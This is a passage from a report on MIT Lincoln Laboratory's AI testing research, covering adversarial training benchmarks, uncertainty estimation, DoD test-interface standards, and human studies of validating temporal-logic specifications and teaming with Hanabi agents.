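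The table gives results on CIFAR-10 when each pixel can change by up to 8/255, about 3% of the brightness range. AutoAttack is a collection of strong attacks that researchers use as a common test.

| Training method | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ten steps | 82.3% | 45.4% | 49.8 |
| PGD, two steps | 83.4% | 44.1% | 15.3 |
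| Single step, random start | 78.4% | 36.0% | 11.1 |
| Adaptive Frank-Wolfe, lower threshold | 83.3% | 41.8% | 11.5 |
| Adaptive Frank-Wolfe, higher threshold | 82.3% | 45.1% | 16.9 |

With the higher threshold, the adaptive method nearly matches ten-step PGD in a third of the time. Compared with two-step PGD, it gains one point under attack, loses one on clean images and takes slightly longer. On CIFAR-100, a harder benchmark with a hundred classes, two-step PGD scored slightly higher under AutoAttack (22.0% against 21.6%) in almost the same time. I think the distortion signal is the more lasting contribution, since it explains when low-compute training can be trusted. The case for adapting the number of steps is stronger for larger perturbations. At 16/255 on CIFAR-10, two-step PGD scored 16.5% against 22.6% for ten steps, and Tsiligkaridis and Roberts report that the adaptive method improves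 substantially on the single-step methods.

By 2024 other groups had surpassed these scores, passing 70% on CIFAR-10 at the same perturbation size with much larger networks and many millions of synthetic training images. That is still well below what ordinary networks achieve on clean images.

### Models that report their uncertainty

An adversarially trained classifier still assigns every input to one of the classes it was trained on. If those classes are only cars and trucks, it labels a boat as a car or a truck, possibly with 95% confidence.

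For this problem, Tsiligkaridis developed a training method that MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning System* (2021) calls DEDUCE. The network outputs the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution instead of one set of class probabilities. The distribution describes how plausible each set of probabilities is. With two classes, car and truck, the parameters (9, 1) and (900, 100) both give "car" an average probability of 90%, but the standard deviation is about 9 percentage points for the first and 1 for the second. The sum of the parameters therefore indicates how much evidence the network has. The parameters (1, 1) represent no evidence and make every split between car and truck equally plausible.

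One part of the training objective limits the expected size of the largest error in the class probabilities. The other penalizes evidence for wrong classes, so that any mistaken prediction should have little evidence behind it. The method requires no examples of anomalous data and no change to the network's architecture.

According to the laboratory, DEDUCE outperformed the best existing networks and detected errors, anomalous data and adversarial examples on image benchmarks. It also identified ambiguous cases in diagnosing a heart condition and in predicting shock in trauma patients. The 2021 document, a technology-transfer brochure, gives no error rates. More fundamentally, an attacker who knows about the uncertainty estimate can include it in the attack's objective and search for a perturbation that produces both a wrong label and strong evidence. Results against attackers who ignore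 the estimate are a poor guide to how DEDUCE would perform in this case. In 2023, after DEDUCE was developed, the National Academies found that AI models cannot robustly detect unfamiliar data.

The laboratory has continued this line of work with EQUINE, an open-source library whose latest version dates from May 2026. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Establishing Quantified Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (2024) describes EQUINE's two outputs. The first is a calibrated probability for each label, so that about 70% of the predictions made with 70% confidence should be right. The second is a score for whether the input resembles the training data. The score is necessary because probabilities that are calibrated on familiar data can be wrong on unfamiliar data. An operator who sees "car, 70%" beside a very low score has a reason to disregard the 70%.

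### Common interfaces for DoD's testers

Separate tools are of limited use if a test team has to rewrite code to use each one with its model. *Technologies for Reliable AI Test and Evaluation* (Hamilton, Botkin and colleagues, 2024) describes a library of common interfaces that laboratory staff, including three of the toolbox's five authors, were building with funding from the Chief Digital and AI Office. The paper illustrates the library by comparing the accuracy of two vision models on clean and perturbed images.

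The office's program for such software is the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC). *CDAO JATIC* (2024), by Kitware, which builds two of the program's tools, describes DoD testing as fragmented, with programs developing their own tools and little guarantee that these tools are mature or work together. JATIC's common standard is a library called MAITE (Modular AI Trustworthy Engineering). The laboratory very probably developed MAITE, alone or with others, because the laboratory's AI technology account hosts the documentation and MAITE closely matches the library that Hamilton and colleagues describe.

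MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *MAITE's Vision for Interoperability in AI Test and Evaluation* defines five kinds of component: datasets, loaders that deliver the data in batches, augmentations that modify the data, models, and metrics. For each kind, the MAITE standard specifies the functions a component must offer and the types of its inputs and outputs. If DoD had ten models and eight testing tools, connecting every model to every tool could take 80 adapters without a standard. A shared standard would reduce the maximum to 18, one for each model and each tool.

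Programmers can check automatically that a component has the required functions and types, but not that its contents have the intended meaning. If class 3 is "truck" in the dataset and "tank" in the model, the code can pass the check and still produce a worthless score. MAITE also does not yet set a standard for recording how someone assembled a whole test, the kind of record hydra-zen was designed to keep.

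A more serious limitation for worst-case testing is that MAITE only requires a model to accept inputs and return predictions. The searches described above also need gradients, so a model can meet the standard without supporting them. A 2025 release also lets testers compute metrics from predictions made in advance, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Changelog* (2025). That helps when a contractor won't hand over its model, but testers can't run these searches on a fixed set of past predictions.

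MAITE is under active development, and piwheels' *maite* lists 15 releases between December 2023 and December 2025. It covers supervised models, such as image classifiers and object detectors, but not the agents that DoD has begun to deploy. DoD's AI office lists JATIC among its testing resources. In 2024, Kitware described efforts to move the tools into more operational settings. Neither source names a fielded system that testers have evaluated with the tools.

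### Small perturbations and realistic ones

Most of the attacks in this research change each pixel slightly and limit the total size of the change. Critics object that real conditions and opponents can exceed such limits. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. Increasing each number by 0.1 would brighten the image without confusing a person, but the change has Euclidean size 0.1 × √3072, or about 5.5, nearly three times the largest perturbation in the laboratory's demonstration. Robustness to changes up to size 2 therefore doesn't guarantee robustness to a slight increase in brightness. Fog, rotation or a net thrown over a vehicle can produce much larger changes.

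Soklaski and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. Their general formulation replaces the sum *x* + *δ* with a transformation *g* that has parameters *δ*, such as an angle of rotation or the density of fog. The tester searches for the most damaging angle or density. They also allow one *δ* for a whole dataset instead of one for each image. This is closer to the situation of an enemy who has to choose a single camouflage pattern before knowing what the camera will see.

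This answers the objection only in principle. The 2022 examples all use simple additive changes, and the paper leaves more varied perturbations to future work. Someone must also write a *g* that realistically models how fog affects a sensor, which requires more knowledge of optics and weather than of optimization.

The Natural Robustness Toolkit (NRTK), Kitware's contribution to JATIC, supplies some of these transformations. It simulates the effects of particular sensors and conditions, and NRTK's *JATIC Interoperability* explains how to use these simulations as MAITE augmentations. A test team can then measure accuracy under each simulated condition. If a condition has a single parameter, such as an angle, the team can test every degree without gradients. Testing every combination of many parameters is impractical, so the team must either search the combinations, using gradients if the model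 and the simulation provide them, or accept that an opponent may find one it didn't try.

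## Experiments on whether people can check and work with AI

The tests described so far measure a model without its user, but laboratory staff treated the operator as part of the system in their response to NIST. Ho Chit Siu and other laboratory researchers have since tested whether people can check the rules an autonomous system follows and whether they can cooperate with an AI teammate. People did worse at both than many designers of such systems had assumed.

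### What a specification has to guarantee

Engineers can use formal logic, a language in which every symbol has one exact meaning, to specify what an autonomous system must do. Many researchers see this as an answer to the opacity of neural networks, because logical rules refer to things like positions and times, while a single network parameter means nothing to a reader. Algorithms can also learn such rules from examples of behavior. These researchers argue that people who can read the rules can check that a robot will do what they want before they switch it on.

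Signal temporal logic (STL) is one such language. G[*a*,*b*] means that the statement after it holds at every moment from *a* to *b*, and F[*a*,*b*] means that it holds at least once in that period. Suppose a robot plays a simple version of capture the flag on a grid. It starts at (0, 0), wins if it reaches a flag at (8, 3) within 30 steps, and loses if it comes within one square of a stationary guard at (4, 6). An engineer writes this specification, where ∧ means "and":

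F[0,30](*x* = 8 ∧ *y* = 3) ∧ G[0,30](*y* ≤ 5)

The formula requires the robot to stand on the flag's square at some point in the first 30 steps and never to go above row 5. A specification is valid only if every plan it permits wins. Many permitted plans do win, such as going along row 0 and then up to the flag, but this specification is invalid because it also permits a detour through (4, 5), right beside the guard. Changing the limit to *y* ≤ 4 makes the specification valid. With a limit of *y* ≤ 2, it is invalid because the flag is in row 3, so no plan can meet both requirements.

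Computers are good at verification, which here means checking that a plan obeys the formula. The person's job is validation, which means checking that the formula guarantees the outcome they want.

### Approving plans that can fail

In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 adults to validate specifications for a capture-the-flag game. Most were volunteers from the general public, but the researchers also recruited from formal methods research groups. After instructions and practice questions with feedback, each participant judged 30 cases drawn at random from a set of 60. Each case had a starting position and a specification for the blue team, shown as a raw formula, indented English text or a decision tree. Participants answered that the specification was valid, that no plan could satisfy it, or that it allowed blue to lose, and then rated their confidence.

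The average score was 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing among the three answers would give 33%, but always answering "valid" would have given about 50%, because half of the specifications were valid.

Participants approved specifications more often than they rejected them, both when the specifications were valid and when they allowed blue to lose. The researchers suspect that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. In a safety check, wrongly approving a specification is more dangerous than wrongly rejecting one. For example, if half of all specifications were valid, and a reviewer approved 70% of the valid ones and 60% of the invalid ones, 54% of the approved specifications would be valid, barely more than the 50% before review.

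Format made no significant difference to accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols are unlikely to be the whole problem. Participants tended to prefer the English text, however. The researchers also did not detect an effect of complexity, but their specifications had only 17 to 49 symbols, which is short compared with the rules a real robot would need.

Participants who were more familiar with formal methods tended to score slightly higher (the correlation was 0.28), but scores varied widely even among the 13 who rated themselves as familiar. Those 13 were very confident, and about equally so whether they were right or wrong. If this holds more generally, a commander could not use a specialist's confidence to decide which specifications need rechecking. However, the group was small, and formal methods researchers don't usually validate specifications by hand.

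Siu, Leahy and Mann also reviewed publications on temporal logic from 2012 to 2022 and found 25 that claimed their specifications were interpretable. Three of these cited relevant social science, and none tested the claim on people other than the authors.

The researchers do not treat 45% as an estimate of how people would perform on real robots. The task was new to everyone and the training was short. Participants also did not know how often such specifications are valid, which regular users would learn. A correct answer earned 67 cents and a wrong one cost nothing, whereas a mistake with a real system could end someone's career or kill someone. The results still undermine the claim that specifications are readable simply because they are logical, and anyone who makes it now needs evidence about particular users and tasks.

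### Making people show their work

In *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried active learning as a remedy, a teaching method in which students work with the material instead of only reading it. They recruited 55 people, again mostly from the general public, and each judged ten specifications as valid or invalid.

Two of the three groups had to draw routes on the map before answering. Participants in these groups had to draw three routes that obeyed the specification and won before they could answer "valid", or one that obeyed it and lost before they could answer "invalid". In one of these two groups, software checked each route and rejected any that broke the specification. The control group answered without having to draw routes. The accuracy and time figures below exclude eight people who gave up, and the table excludes four who did the task while thinking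 aloud.

| Group | Participants | Gave up | Accuracy (mean ± standard deviation) | Average time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 17 | 4 | 62 ± 13% | 20 |
| Drew routes, no feedback | 18 | 3 | 66 ± 16% | 36 |
| Drew routes, with feedback | 16 | 1 | 67 ± 16% | 40 |

Active learning roughly doubled the time people spent, but the differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. Feedback seemed to reduce frustration more than error. Only one participant who received it expressed confusion or frustration afterward, compared with eight in the other route-drawing condition. The study was too small to rule out a useful benefit, as a rough 95% range for the feedback group's advantage over the control group is −6 to +16 percentage points. It also lasted only one session, while much of the evidence for active learning comes from courses that last a semester or more.

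The overall average of 65% isn't comparable with the earlier 45%. With only two possible answers, guessing gives 50%. The second experiment found no significant difference in accuracy between valid and invalid specifications, so the evidence for a bias toward approval is weaker than the evidence for low accuracy.

Drawing routes can even mislead people. When judging invalid specifications, participants in the group without feedback drew routes that obeyed the specification more often when they answered wrongly than when they answered correctly. A participant can draw three winning routes that obey the specification and miss a fourth that obeys it but loses. Some of the correct answers probably relied on losing routes that the specification did not permit, since 34% of the routes this group drew broke it.

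One participant had a better strategy, imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught. Hurley and colleagues suggest that software could support this kind of search by showing people borderline cases. STL makes this feasible because a computer can calculate the margin by which a plan satisfies a rule. In the example above, a plan that enters row 5 satisfies *y* ≤ 5 with no margin, and the losing detour is one such plan. The researchers did not test whether seeing such plans helps.

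One objection to both experiments is that a computer could have done the participants' job, because winning the game has an exact definition. Hurley and colleagues acknowledge this, but they needed an exact goal to mark answers right or wrong. They argue that people who can't validate a simple intention will probably do worse with one like "watch out for nearby cyclists". People may instead reason better about situations they know, but older experiments that Siu, Leahy and Mann discuss found that even trained computer scientists fell back on everyday assumptions when a specification referred to real things.

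### Scores and preferences in a cooperative card game

An operator may also have to work with an AI system whose rules nobody can read. The laboratory has studied this with Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players try to build five piles of cards, one for each color, in ascending order. Players can see their partner's cards but not their own, and can communicate only through a limited number of hints about color or number. The maximum score is 25. To play well, a player has to work out why their partner chose a particular hint.

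In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (2021), Siu, Peña and colleagues had 29 people play three games with each of two agents, without telling them which was which. Five of the eight authors worked at the laboratory, two at the Air Force's AI Accelerator and one at MIT. One agent, SmartBot, follows rules that a programmer wrote. The other, Other-Play, learned by reinforcement learning, trying many actions and adjusting toward those that raised its score. Its designers trained it to cooperate with new partners, and it held the record for games between AI agents that had not trained together. The researchers expected people to score higher with Other-Play than with SmartBot and to like it more.

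Scores with SmartBot and Other-Play did not differ significantly, but participants preferred SmartBot on seven of eight comparison questions, including those on trust, reliability and how well they understood the agent. They had no clear preference on the eighth question, which asked about mental workload. Some participants reported that Other-Play took little mental effort because they had given up on cooperating with it.

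Three participants reached 24 points in a game with Other-Play, yet all three gave SmartBot the strongest possible preference. Their totals over three games were 57, 68 and 70 with Other-Play, and 28, 48 and 35 with SmartBot. An MIT Lincoln Laboratory article says that all 29 participants preferred SmartBot, but the research paper reports only a significant average preference.

A likely explanation is that Other-Play is based on the assumption that its partner learned the game the same way. Some versions use a color hint to signal that they will discard their fifth card, a convention that a person could discover only by observing them for a long time. Human players usually agree on conventions before a game and discuss their mistakes afterward, but the experiment allowed neither.

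The 2021 study used only two agents, so it could not show whether people dislike learned agents in general or just the one they played with. For *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025), Siu, Peña and two colleagues, all laboratory researchers, therefore had 241 people play with eight agents. People rated some of the learned agents highest, so the 2021 result does not reflect a general preference for hand-written rules.

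The finding about scores held up better. The correlation between a team's score and people's ratings of its teamwork was 0.35, and it fell to 0.20 when the researchers left out an agent that played at random. Squaring these correlations shows that, in a simple linear model, score accounts for 12% of the variation in ratings with the random agent and 4% without it. People can evidently tell a hopeless partner from a competent one, but among competent partners, score is a weak predictor of which ones they will like.

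Some measures that need no human players predicted preferences better, including how varied an agent's actions are and how well it works with other AI agents. Developers could use such measures to screen agents before running human trials. But eight agents are a small sample, however many people rate them, so the same measures may not predict preferences for a new agent.

The low ratings are harder to interpret because neither experiment included human partners. People might also be irritated by a human stranger who plays under the same restrictions. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) describes an experiment that compared human and AI partners. In it, 94 people each played two games with another person, two with a rule-based agent and two with a learned one.

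### Explanations and trust

Ross Allen, who co-wrote both Hanabi studies, told MIT Lincoln Laboratory in 2021 that if players could ask the agent why it had made a strange move and get a sensible answer, they would come to trust it, even though its decisions had not changed.

*Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a study from outside the laboratory, gives this idea only partial support. It compared people's trust in plans from a language model with their trust in plans from conventional planning software. Trust depended mainly on whether the plans were correct. The model's explanations helped people judge the plans more accurately but had limited effect on trust. This may be a better result for military users than the one Allen hoped for, because an explanation that raises trust without improving judgment would make a faulty system more dangerous.

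Developers rarely run such tests. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and two colleagues at the laboratory (2025) searched a large database for research on explainable AI, whose methods include generating images of what a network has learned, as the rAI-toolbox can. They found 18,254 papers, of which 253 had phrases such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment" in their titles or abstracts. The researchers read those 253 and found that 128, or 0.7% of the total, had tested an explanation on people.

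The true share is probably higher, because the search terms did not include "user study", a common name for this kind of test, and the researchers did not read the other 18,001 papers. They point out that even a tenfold error would raise the figure only to 7%. Even if the search missed some papers, 109 of the 237 relevant ones they read reported no test on people, although their titles or abstracts suggested human involvement.

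The tests were often poor as well. Some researchers asked participants little more than whether they found a method explainable, and 13 papers didn't report how many people took part. Many studies used college students in place of pilots, doctors or cybersecurity experts. Suh and colleagues doubt that such results carry over to the intended users.

### From volunteers to military operators

The same doubt applies to the laboratory's own experiments, none of which tested trained operators on their own equipment. Siu nevertheless argues that the Hanabi results are a warning. In the 2021 study, the 19 self-rated experts judged Other-Play much more harshly than the ten novices did, while the two groups rated SmartBot about the same. Siu told MIT Lincoln Laboratory that a guidance system for missile defense would go to people who have done the job on ships for 25 years, and that they would probably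 show the same bias.

Some outside evidence suggests that experts are harder for AI to work with. In the small number of games in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022), Hanabi agents tended to do better with non-experts, while players with more than 500 hours of experience did best with one another.

But a ship's crew differs from a group of Hanabi players in ways that could reduce the problem. The crew trains together for months, and instructors can teach its members how a system tends to behave. Participants in the 2021 study played three games with each agent, and their scores were still rising in the second set. Military users may also have to use a system they dislike, so a low rating would not necessarily mean that they ignore it.

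The experiments also provide little evidence on whether people relied on the agents when they should have. A crew may follow bad advice from a system it likes or reject good advice from one it dislikes. To find out, researchers would have to record which of an agent's suggestions were good and which ones people followed. Trust ratings can't replace that record, since the three players who scored highest with Other-Play still preferred SmartBot.

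Operators might do better or worse than the volunteers in the validation experiments. They would know the mission and have more at stake, but they would also face longer specifications and moving opponents, whereas the red players in both experiments stood still. A short course might not prepare them. In the older research that Siu, Leahy and Mann review, years of experience with formal methods predicted correct interpretation better than the type of training did.

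DoD could leave validation to specialists instead of operators. The 2023 results suggest that knowing logic would not be enough to qualify them. Hurley and colleagues propose testing people whose job is to find cases that satisfy a rule's wording but defeat its purpose, such as lawyers, compliance officers and forensic accountants.
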